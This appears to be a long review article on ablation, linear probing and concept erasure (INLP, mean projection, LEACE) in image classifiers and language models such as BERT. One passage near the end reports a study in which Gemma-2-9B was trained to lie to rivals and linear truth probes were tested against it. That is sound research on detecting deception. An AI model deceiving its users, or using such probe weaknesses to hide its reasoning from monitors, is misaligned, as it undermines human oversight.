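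The 2022 study describes the relation between position in the grid and damage as discontinuous, because the corner cell stands out so sharply from its neighbours. A gradual relation could produce the same pattern, partly because each strip has only four cells and the most active cell includes every unit above the cut-off, however extreme. If most units in a strip are quiet and a few are very active, the last cell will have much higher average activity than the one before it.

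The other reason is the rank measure. Suppose the correct class scores 12 and 200 other classes score above 1, the highest of them at 6. An ablation that lowers the correct class's score by 5 leaves it in first place, at 7, with a rank deficit of 0. An ablation that lowers it by 11, only about twice as much, leaves it at 1, below all 200 of those classes, with a rank deficit of 200. The same effect could explain part of the difference between "bookcase" and "junco", if the network separates juncos from other classes by a wider margin.

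The size of an activation is also an imperfect measure of what a unit contributes. An activation of 1 with an outgoing weight of 10 adds as much to the next layer as an activation of 10 with a weight of 1. Zeroing units with small activations can therefore be very damaging if their outgoing weights are large. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) examines the separate question of whether the largest weights are the important ones. It ranks every weight in a network by absolute value and tests one interval of the ranking at a time.

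### Experiments that would decide

Mean ablation would be the simplest check. Replacing a unit's activation with its mean changes the activation by about b − a, or −√2 × s, on the target class. The average size of the change therefore depends on selectivity instead of magnitude. In the table, all four selective units change by 8, while both unselective units stay the same on average. The silent units also become testable, because the ablation gives them an activation they would normally have on other classes.

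If the size of the change explains Hayne's pattern, very active cells should lose most of their advantage under mean ablation, and ablating cells selective against the target should start to do damage. If the network depends on the units in the corner cell, that cell should still stand out.

Mean ablation that gives a silent unit an activation of 8 adds misleading evidence for another class, so a fall in rank would come from that evidence and not from lost information. The fall would still show that the later layers respond to the unit when they score the target class. Zero ablation cannot show this, because it leaves a silent unit unchanged.

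Using a replacement value other than zero does not always solve the problem. Pochinkov (2024) compares several ablation methods and proposes "peak ablation", which replaces a unit's activation with its most common value. For a unit that is inactive on most photographs, that value is zero or close to it, so peak ablation would have the same problem as zero ablation.

A direct test would be to make equal-sized changes in different cells. Suppose the units in the corner cell have an activation of 18 on the target class and those in a less active selective cell have 8.

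1. Set the quieter cell to zero. Each of its units changes by 8.
2. Restore it, and reduce the units in the corner cell from 18 to 10, so that they also change by 8.
3. Compare the two rank deficits.

If the corner cell still does far more damage, the size of the change cannot explain the difference. If the two deficits are about equal, the original result mostly reflects how active the units were. Kousar and Zia's shuffled control would also test whether it matters which units change, but it would be uninformative for a silent cell, which has no changes to shuffle.

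The original data may help show whether selectivity matters in its own right, without any new ablations. They include a value of a for every unit and a rank deficit for every cell. If damage depends only on how active the units are on the target class, cells with the same average a should have similar rank deficits, whether or not they are selective for the target. If damage is consistently higher in the selective cells, selectivity matters too.

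### A mistake about batch normalization

Hayne and colleagues suggest that batch normalization may affect how widely the damage spreads across the grid, because earlier work found that it distributes information about a class over more units. They state that both MobileNetV2 and VGG16 use it, but this seems to be an error for VGG16. They downloaded the trained network from Keras, a software library, and TensorFlow's *VGG16 model for Keras* contains only convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, with no batch normalization. PyTorch, another library, offers versions without and with batch normalization as separate models, "VGG-16" and "VGG-16-BN".

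The correction makes their suggestion more plausible. VGG16's damage was concentrated in one cell, so it would have been an exception if it had used batch normalization. AlexNet, the other network with concentrated damage, is older than the technique. The standard versions of ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where more cells mattered, both include it. So in this small sample, the damage was more spread out in the two networks that use batch normalization than in the two that don't.

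Four networks are too few to settle the matter, and these differ in other ways. ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 also have shortcut connections, which carry activations around a group of layers and could let information bypass an ablated cell. Some layers in MobileNetV2 can output negative values. If the experiment included those layers, a unit averaging −15 would count as one of the least active, although setting it to zero would change it by 15. This could make damage appear in unexpected parts of the grid. Running the experiment on VGG-16 and VGG-16-BN would give a much cleaner comparison, since the two have almost the same design.

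### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Hayne and colleagues call the relation between probe accuracy and damage "weak", and say that an interaction between selectivity and magnitude "better predicts" the damage. Both are quantitative claims, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient, regression or significance test for either. The evidence is a set of coloured grids, with a colour scale that covers the range of scores for each class. The grids show that the pattern for probes differs from the pattern for ablations, but not how weak the relation is or how much the interaction improves the prediction.

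Pooling all the cells in AlexNet could produce a positive correlation between probe accuracy and damage even if the two were unrelated within every layer, because both tend to rise with depth. Amjad and colleagues found the same problem in earlier work on selectivity. It would be safer to calculate a separate correlation for each grid and then average them. A single grid has only sixteen cells, so its rank correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. AlexNet has 350 grids, though those for different layers and classes are not fully independent.

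The evidence for the other three networks is more limited because it covers only eight classes per network. The difference between "bookcase" and "junco" shows how much results can vary between classes.

The authors acknowledge three limitations:

- They studied selectivity for whole classes, and not for simpler features such as edges, which may play a different role. They also left out other measures of importance, such as mutual information.
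- They chose the number of cells by hand, and a cell holds more units in a wide layer than in a narrow one, so scores from different layers are hard to compare.
- They measured the effect of each ablation only at the network's output and did not look at what changed in the layers between.

Cell size can differ greatly between layers. VGG16's convolutional layers have 64 to 512 feature maps, and its two hidden fully connected layers have 4,096 units each. If each feature map counts as one unit, a cell contains 4 to 32 units in the convolutional layers and 256 in the hidden fully connected ones. Hayne and colleagues therefore combine ablations of very different sizes when they average the grids across layers to compare the four networks. This does not affect comparisons within a layer, which are the ones relevant to the main claim.

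### From single networks to comparisons between representations

Two of the study's researchers later applied the same distinction to representation similarity metrics, which use one number to measure how similarly two sets of activations, perhaps from different networks, represent their inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), for example, checks whether pairs of inputs that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. The Procrustes distance rotates one set to fit the other as well as possible and measures the remaining gap. Methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) look for weighted combinations of units in each set that rise and fall together.

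Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated groups of units to test what representation similarity metrics respond to. They recorded changes in linear decodability, to measure the information available, and changes in the network's performance, to measure the information it used. A metric that captures function should follow the changes in performance, but all the metrics they tested were more sensitive to changes in linear decodability. CKA and Procrustes did better than the CCA methods on average, though their advantage was smaller for performance. Two networks could therefore score as similar because the same properties are decodable from both, even if only one of them relies on those properties.

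## What happens to a language model when a decoded property is removed?

Ablating units, as Hayne and colleagues did, is a poor way to remove a property that many units share. Removing one unit would leave most of the property in place, and removing all of them would destroy much else. Language model researchers have therefore tried to remove the property itself, by applying directional ablation to the directions that a probe finds. *Causal Abstraction* treats this as a form of ablation that can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

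### Iterative nullspace projection

Subtracting one probe's direction is rarely enough, because a newly trained probe can often find another direction that still predicts the property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. Their algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
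2. Ablate the probe's direction. If the property has more than two classes, the probe has one direction per class, and all of them go.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until the new probe does no better than the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

The nullspace of a probe is the set of vectors h for which w·h = 0, and step 2 moves every activation vector into it. Each new probe's direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so for a yes-or-no property the result after n rounds is

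h' = h − (h·ŵ₁)ŵ₁ − … − (h·ŵₙ)ŵₙ

The four photographs from Haufe's example illustrate two rounds. The first unit's activation is posture plus brightness, and the second unit's is brightness alone. Half the animals are sitting, so the majority rate is 50%.

- **Round 1.** INLP subtracts the best probe's direction, (1, −1).
- **Round 2.** The two units now have equal activations on every photograph. A probe with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 still classifies three of the four correctly, so INLP subtracts that direction too.

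| Photograph | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, dark | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Sitting, bright | (5, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) | (0, 0) |
| Standing, dark | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Standing, bright | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Best linear probe | 100% | 75% | 50% |

INLP has removed posture, but also brightness. Two rounds would not remove everything from a real layer, which has hundreds of dimensions, but many rounds can still remove a lot of other information.

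Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender. In one test on word embeddings, a linear probe distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so INLP had removed only the gender information that a linear probe can detect.

### Amnesic probing

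In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses. BERT is a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. They removed one property at a time from its last layer, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. In the main test they left the word in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it and was about 94% accurate before any removal.

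As one control, they removed the same number of random directions. As another, they attached a code for each word's correct label to the erased vector and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority rate) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Random control | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
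| Dependency label (e.g. subject, object) | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity (e.g. person, place) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

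Some restored scores exceed 94% because the extra label and the retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing was removed.

Coarse part of speech and named entities pass both controls. Removing them damaged word prediction more than removing random directions did, and restoring the label repaired the damage. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need at this point. The probe beats the majority rate by about 25 points, yet removing the boundaries slightly improved word prediction. The probabilities that BERT gave to all the other words also hardly changed, so there was no large effect that word accuracy failed to measure. For named entities, the probe beats the majority rate by only 7 points, but removing them lowered word accuracy by 11 points.

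Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the word hidden, which is how BERT was trained. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from about 57% to 33.3%, while the random control lowered it to 54.6%. BERT made the kind of mistakes that losing part of speech should cause, such as predicting "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". For about 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

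Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties the correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The contrast between named entities and phrase boundaries is more convincing evidence.

The number of directions removed predicts the damage much better, and it ranks the six properties in exactly the same order as lost accuracy does. The raw losses are therefore a poor guide to which property matters most, which is why Elazar and colleagues decline to compare properties. The gap between each removal and its own random control is a fairer measure. It is 44 points for fine part of speech, 28 for coarse part of speech, 9 for named entities and 5 for dependency labels.

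### Why the result for dependency labels is weak

Removing dependency labels with INLP lowered word accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop in the experiment. Removing 738 random directions from a space of 768, which leaves only 30, lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so only 5 points of the drop exceed the effect of random removal. Restoring the labels raised accuracy only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other useful information too.

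With the word hidden, INLP ran until it found 820 directions for dependency labels, more than the space has dimensions. BERT's accuracy was 4.67% after both the real and the random removal. Both had erased all the information in the vectors, so BERT could only give the same answer for every word. These results therefore don't show whether BERT uses dependency labels.

### Mean projection and LEACE

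INLP takes so many rounds because, as in Haufe's example, a probe's weights can differ from the pattern in which the property changes the activations. For a yes-or-no property, mean projection instead removes the direction between the average activation vectors of the two classes. For more classes, it removes one direction per class, from the average of all the others to the average of that class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared one round of mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP on gender in word embeddings. Linear probes did about as badly after either method, but mean projection changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

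*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can do no better than a constant answer if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. A linear probe's average output on a class equals its output at the class average, so if all the averages are the same, non-zero weights cannot improve its predictions.

The theorem covers the usual losses for fitting probes, but not accuracy. Suppose one class has activations −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and another has 0, 0 and 0. Both classes average 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six activations correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about a measure that depends on how a probe ranks pairs of inputs.

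Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For a yes-or-no property it is

h' = h − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Here μ is the average activation vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and c lists each unit's covariance with the property. For the four photographs, μ = (2.5, 2), c = (0.25, 0), and Σ has rows (4.25, 4) and (4, 4). The formula subtracts h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 from the first unit and leaves the second unchanged. So LEACE measures posture with the decoder's weights, (1, −1), but subtracts it along Haufe's pattern, (1, 0).

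| Photograph | Start | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, dark | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Sitting, bright | (5, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (4.5, 4) |
| Standing, dark | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Standing, bright | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (4.5, 4) |
| Average squared change | | 18.5 | 10.5 | 0.25 |

All three methods remove posture. Mean projection keeps brightness in the second unit, and LEACE keeps it in both.

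### Amnesic probing with better removal

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of Elazar's tests with all three methods. Fokkens and Sommerauer had helped to develop mean projection. The table shows BERT's word accuracy, with the random control in brackets. Accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

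| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Mean projection and LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12 directions, while INLP removed 779, 765 and 240. Probes did about equally badly after every method, usually within a few points of the majority rate, so most of the damage in the INLP experiments probably came from the loss of other information. BERT's last layer still seems to use part of speech, but removing the coarse tags with LEACE lowers performance by about 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study. Removing dependency labels now has an effect that the random control doesn't match.

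Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% for dependency labels and 92% for fine part of speech after INLP.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP failed the random control for two of the properties, since removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones found by INLP. This conclusion is too harsh, because the control removed more dimensions than INLP did. Many of INLP's directions were redundant, so subtracting 779 of them removed only 629 independent dimensions from the data. Random directions are almost never redundant, so subtracting 779 of them removes all 768 dimensions of the space. A fair control would have removed 629 dimensions.

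The control for mean projection has the opposite problem of removing too little. Removing 41 random directions takes away about 5% of the vectors' squared length, while mean projection removed roughly 30% for dependency labels, as implied by the average cosine similarity of 0.83 between the original and erased vectors. A random change of that size might also have done some damage. The recovery after restoring the labels makes it less likely that the size of the change explains all the damage, but a size-matched control would test this directly.

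The comparison also rests on single runs, and INLP's results can vary a lot. For fine part of speech, the random control left 56.5% accuracy in the original study and 4.9% in the repetition, because INLP ran for more rounds the second time. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data to repeat the tests on named entities and phrase boundaries. They doubt that those tests would have added much, but phrase boundaries are the main example of a readable property that BERT doesn't need, so repeating that test would have been useful.

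### Measuring completeness and specificity

A removal has to be complete, because otherwise a small effect may mean only that the model used what was left of the property. It also has to leave other properties intact, because otherwise a large effect may have nothing to do with the target property.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested both demands on BERT. They call the second one selectivity, but "specificity" is clearer because the idea is unrelated to class selectivity or probe selectivity. BERT had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and were meant to leave the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys") unchanged.

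They scored each method with validation probes, which they trained on separate data in which the two numbers were unrelated. After a perfect removal, the validation probe for the subject should give singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. If it gives singular a probability of p,

completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

If the probe still gives 0.9, completeness is 0.2. Specificity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the other probe's probabilities to the largest change possible. If that probe's probability for singular moves from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so specificity is 0.75. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and specificity, so it is low if either one is low.

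Besides INLP, they tested another linear removal method, RLACE, and four methods that change the subject's number instead of removing it. AlterRep uses INLP's probes but pushes the activations to the other side of each probe's boundary. The other three adjust the activations until a nonlinear probe changes its answer. These are the scores in the last layer:

| Method | What it does to the number | Completeness | Specificity | Reliability |
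|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes it, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes it, nonlinearly | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes it, nonlinearly | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes it, nonlinearly | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method did well on both scores in every layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in the first nine layers, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 0.83 on average.

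INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, yet INLP scores 0.33 for completeness and AlterRep scores 1.00. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem. An English subject can change from "boy" to "boys", but it always has a number. The validation probes weren't trained on activations like those that a removal produces, so their outputs may be arbitrary. If so, INLP's low score partly reflects the probes, and the removal may be more complete than the score indicates. But BERT's later layers weren't trained on such activations either, which is a reason to keep the validation probes fixed instead of training new ones after the removal, as a refit check does.

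Changing a property also allows a more specific prediction than removing it. If BERT uses the subject's number, removing it should reduce the model's choice of verb form to chance, while changing it should make the model choose the wrong form. AlterRep changed the number, and accuracy fell from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings.

The study covers one model, one task and two properties, and it does not include mean projection or LEACE. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, but all four methods in its main comparison change properties rather than remove them.

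### Correlated features

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that using probes to remove a property can damage a model that never used it. They prove that a probe may use features correlated with the property even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose one unit responds to whether a photograph was taken outdoors and another to posture.

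| Photograph | Outdoors unit | Posture unit | Both units after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, outdoors | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Sitting, indoors | −1 | 3 | (−2, 2) |
| Standing, indoors | −1 | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Standing, outdoors | 1 | −3 | (2, −2) |

The posture unit alone separates sitting from standing with a margin of 1. The outdoors unit averages 0 for both postures. But a probe that weights the two units equally has a margin of √2 ≈ 1.4, because the two photographs nearest the boundary happen to differ on both units. The fitted probe therefore uses both.

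Suppose the network has to tell outdoor photographs from indoor ones and uses only the outdoors unit to do so. After we subtract the probe's direction, that unit is 0 for two of the photographs, and the network can no longer classify them. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network had used posture.

Restoring the label would not expose the mistake. If we give the retrained final step a label of +1 for sitting and −1 for standing, it can add this to the outdoors unit and recover the original values of 1, −1, −1 and 1. So an ablation can pass Elazar's second control for the wrong reason.

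To test the argument on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the property never varied, then used INLP to remove it. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was whether a sentence contained a negation such as "never". Removing negation eventually reduced the classifier to guessing, unless negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data given to INLP. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy after INLP was used to remove the author's gender or race. Kumar and colleagues conclude that someone using amnesic probing would wrongly infer that all these classifiers used the property.

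As with Ravichander's networks, training on data in which a property never varies doesn't guarantee that a classifier ignores it. The synthetic experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers could change the property in the text and observe the classifier's output. The classifier detected number words, and the property was sentence length. INLP again reduced the classifier to guessing. Partway through the removal, changing a sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal began, so INLP had made the classifier depend on a property it was supposed to remove.

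INLP also shortens the vectors with each round and can eventually reduce them to zero, as it did with the four photographs. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to avoid this by using the gradients of a nonlinear probe.

Canby and colleagues reply that critics have tested only linear removal, and that methods which change a property are more reliable. They also say earlier work tested whether a model could be retrained to use the removed property, when it should have tested whether the existing model uses it. This second reply doesn't apply to Kumar's main experiments, which kept the classifier frozen.

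Mean projection and LEACE answer part of the objection. In the table above, the class averages are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so both methods would leave the outdoors unit unchanged. But if sitting animals were outdoors more often than standing ones, the averages would differ in that unit too. LEACE's theorem implies that no method could then make posture unreadable to linear probes without also changing the outdoors unit.

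Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, question whether removing a property should make it unreadable. Suppose a language model uses the verb "walk" only in the plural, with probability 0.3, and "go" only in the singular, with probability 0.7. One axis of its activations encodes the verb and another encodes number. Erasing the number axis is the right intervention, yet a probe could still infer number from the verb, which carries 0.88 bits of information about it. INLP would continue and erase the verb axis too.

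Before measuring, they combine the number component from one context with the rest of the activation from another, so that the verb no longer predicts the number. By this measure, a single direction from LEACE held a large share of the information about verbal number, and removing it left most other information intact. Changing the activations along that direction controlled the number of the next verb in two language models, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

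An experimenter who knows the model's task can also protect task information directly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant of linear erasure that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task's labels. This prevents some unintended loss of task information when the aim is a fairer classifier. But when the aim is to test whether the model uses the property, the protected features may include the ones through which the model uses it.

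## When does an ablation without effect fail to show that information is unused?

A network may use a property even if ablating that property leaves the network's output unchanged (a null result). Removing phrase boundaries from BERT gave a null result, which seemed to show that BERT did not use them. But a null result can also occur because the ablation left the property readable, because other units carry the same information, or because later parts of the network make up for the loss.

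### A property that survives its own removal

*Refit the Probe*, a preprint by Yuhang Jiang, illustrates the problem with a layer of two units that both hold the same value y, so that h = (y, y). Suppose a probe reads only the first unit. Its direction is (1, 0), and directional ablation gives

h' = (y, y) − y × (1, 0) = (0, y)

The old probe now gives the same answer for every input, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second unit. The effect on the network depends on which unit the later layers read.

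| Later layers read | Value they receive before | Value they receive after | Can a new probe read y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first unit | y | 0 | Yes |
| The second unit | y | y | Yes |

In the second case, the output doesn't change even though the later layers depend entirely on y. Training a new probe on the ablated activations (the refit check) would show that the ablation had not removed y.

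A probe that weighted the two units equally would have avoided the problem, because removing its direction, (1, 1)/√2, turns (y, y) into (0, 0). But fitted probes give more weight to less noisy copies. If both copies contain independent noise, with four times the variance in the second unit, the best weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. Removing the direction (4, 1)/√17 leaves the direction (1, −4)/√17, along which the activations still move by 3/√17 ≈ 0.73 when y rises by 1. If the noise is small, a new probe can read y from that movement almost perfectly.

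### Removing one direction and removing many

Jiang tested this on small networks with four layers of 128 units each. In the parity task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and must output after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the permutation task, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the network must output which of six possible orders they are now in. In the third task, it must output how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang trained each of five kinds of network four times on each task, for a total of 60 runs.

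After one probe direction was removed, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original score in 58 of the 60 runs. On the parity and permutation tasks, the networks lost 0 to 4.9% of their performance. Someone who didn't train a new probe could have concluded from these losses that the networks hardly used the properties.

Jiang then applied INLP, which keeps removing probe directions until new probes fail, with a limit of 100 directions. The measure of damage was

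relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

If accuracy falls from 99% to 51% and chance is 50%, the relative drop is 48/49 ≈ 0.98. The table gives the average over four runs.

| Network | Parity: new probe after removal (chance 50%) | Parity: relative drop | Permutations: new probe after removal (chance 17%) | Permutations: relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
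| Transformer | 66% | 0.95 | 19% | 0.97 |
| Mamba | 51% | 0.46 | 22% | 0.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 52% | 0.97 | 18% | 0.98 |
| LSTM | 86% | 0.97 | 56% | 0.93 |
| GRU | 65% | 0.78 | 35% | 0.85 |

Nine of the ten drops are between 0.78 and 0.98, while removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 0.039. The small effects of removing one direction were therefore false nulls. This is especially clear because the property is also the network's answer. In eight of the ten combinations, Jiang always intervened on the last layer, and a network that reports parity must get it from that layer.

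That also makes the large drops less impressive. Only a normalisation step and the output head come after the last layer, and if the head is linear, as is usual, it can hardly use information that no linear probe can find. The experiment is convincing evidence that removing one direction can fail to reveal that the network needs a property, but weaker evidence that INLP would settle the question in the middle of a network, where nobody knows in advance whether later layers use the property.

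Another problem with the LSTM results on parity is that a new probe was still 86% accurate after INLP, even though the network lost almost all its above-chance accuracy. INLP must have damaged the format in which the network read parity without making parity unavailable. Jiang raises the same objection to removing a single direction. In seven of the ten combinations, some runs reached the limit of 100 removed directions before the probe fell to chance.

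An appendix to the preprint reports that removing one direction lowered parity accuracy by 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, but doesn't reconcile these figures with the range of 0 to 4.9%. The contrast between removing one direction and removing many may therefore be smaller than the main text suggests. The refit results do not depend on this contrast.

An ablation can pass a linear refit check and have no effect even though the network still uses the information. In one Mamba run on parity, INLP removed 23 directions, and a new probe scored 51.4%, close to chance, but the network solved the task as well as before. It must still have been using parity, since it still output parity correctly. Perhaps parity survived in a form that the linear probe could not detect.

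### Erasure in wider networks

Complete removal is harder in wider networks. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained language models with 768 units per layer, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and raised the limit on removed directions to 256. Across the parity and bracket tasks, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, new probes still averaged 54% for Pythia and 64% for Mamba. This partial removal still produced relative drops of 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions. The drops varied widely between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

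Removing a single direction from the same Mamba model had worsened its performance by only 0.02%. The fitted direction carried no more variation than a random one, so the ablation barely changed the activations. This can happen when researchers rescale every unit to the same variability before fitting a probe. Suppose one unit typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1, and the probe gives both rescaled units a weight of 1. The weights on the original activations are then 1/10 = 0.1 and 1/0.1 = 10. The resulting direction lies almost entirely along the unit that hardly varies, so removing that direction has little effect regardless of what the network uses. Jiang disregards a one-direction result unless the direction carries at least three times as much energy as a random one.

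### A truth probe and an inconclusive ablation

Researchers have proposed using linear probes to detect when a language model is lying. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied such probes with a game in which a model has a secret bit and should give its true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer the model is supposed to give (the prescribed answer), so a probe trained only on those trials can't distinguish "the bit is 1" from "the prescribed answer is 1". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels always differ, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer predicts the opposite of the true bit.

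Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a language model, to lie to rivals. The true bit was still readable from the last layer on rival trials, since probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 there. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random example with bit 1 above one with bit 0, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained only on ally trials averaged 0.006 on the same activations, which by itself might suggest that the model had suppressed the truth. The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples, but that doesn't change the finding that the bit was readable.

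To find out whether the model used the bit, Jayabahu removed the probe's direction. The model's behaviour did not change. However, Jayabahu had decided before the experiment that the result would count only if a new probe scored no more than about 0.6, and the new probe scored 1.000. INLP with more directions gave these scores:

| Directions removed | New probe, layer 24 | New probe, layer 32 | Shuffled-label baseline, layer 32 |
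|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 | 0.576 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 | 0.581 |

The baseline is the 95th percentile of probe scores with randomly shuffled labels. It is above 0.5 partly because the measure also counts a reversed ranking as a success. At layer 32, removing two or four directions just met the 0.6 threshold, but every score was above the baseline. Jayabahu therefore drew no conclusion about whether the model used the bit, although the model still told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time.

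The caution seems justified, because replacing the whole residual stream at the same position with the one from an ally trial could reverse the model's answers. The activations there therefore mattered, but the replacement can't show that the truth direction was responsible, because it changes everything in the residual stream at that position, including any information about whether the listener is an ally.

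The number of training examples also affected the refit check. Gemma's layers have 3,584 dimensions. When Jayabahu used fewer examples than dimensions, removing two directions from layer 32 left a score of 0.727, compared with 0.600 with 4,000 examples. With fewer examples, the directions were estimated poorly, so removing them left more of the bit behind.

### Many units with the same feature

Ablating one unit can also have no effect because other units carry the same information. Suppose ten units each have an activation of 1 on function words such as "the" and 0 on other words, and the next layer checks whether their sum exceeds 5. Ablating any one unit leaves a sum of 9 on function words, so testing the units one at a time would show no effect for any of them. Removing the direction that weights all ten equally would reduce every activation to 0, and the sum would no longer exceed 5.

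Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, reports a real case in an unusual language model with 125 million parameters. Part of each feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately, consists of units that compute logical combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates punctuation and function words from content words such as "Nintendo". Ablating it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct next token changed by less than about 0.1%.

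Oskin then removed the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output. The loss rose 148 times as much as when he removed a random direction of equal norm, and the damage was 1.6 times as concentrated on function words. For a direction that marked sentence boundaries, the figures were 228 and 4.2.

The ratios of 148 and 228 may exaggerate the importance of the tested directions, because the random directions were not matched to them for how much their removal changes the activations. In this 768-dimensional space, removing a direction that carried a fifth of an activation vector's squared length would remove about 150 times as much squared length as removing an average random direction. The damage was concentrated on the relevant words, which is better evidence that the content of the tested directions mattered.

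Layers were also redundant with one another. Oskin found that removing the logical units from any one deeper layer had little effect, yet removing them from all layers raised the loss by 5.16 nats, well above the sum of the separate ablations, roughly 3.5 nats. Much of this increase was not specific to the logical units, since removing the same number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats.

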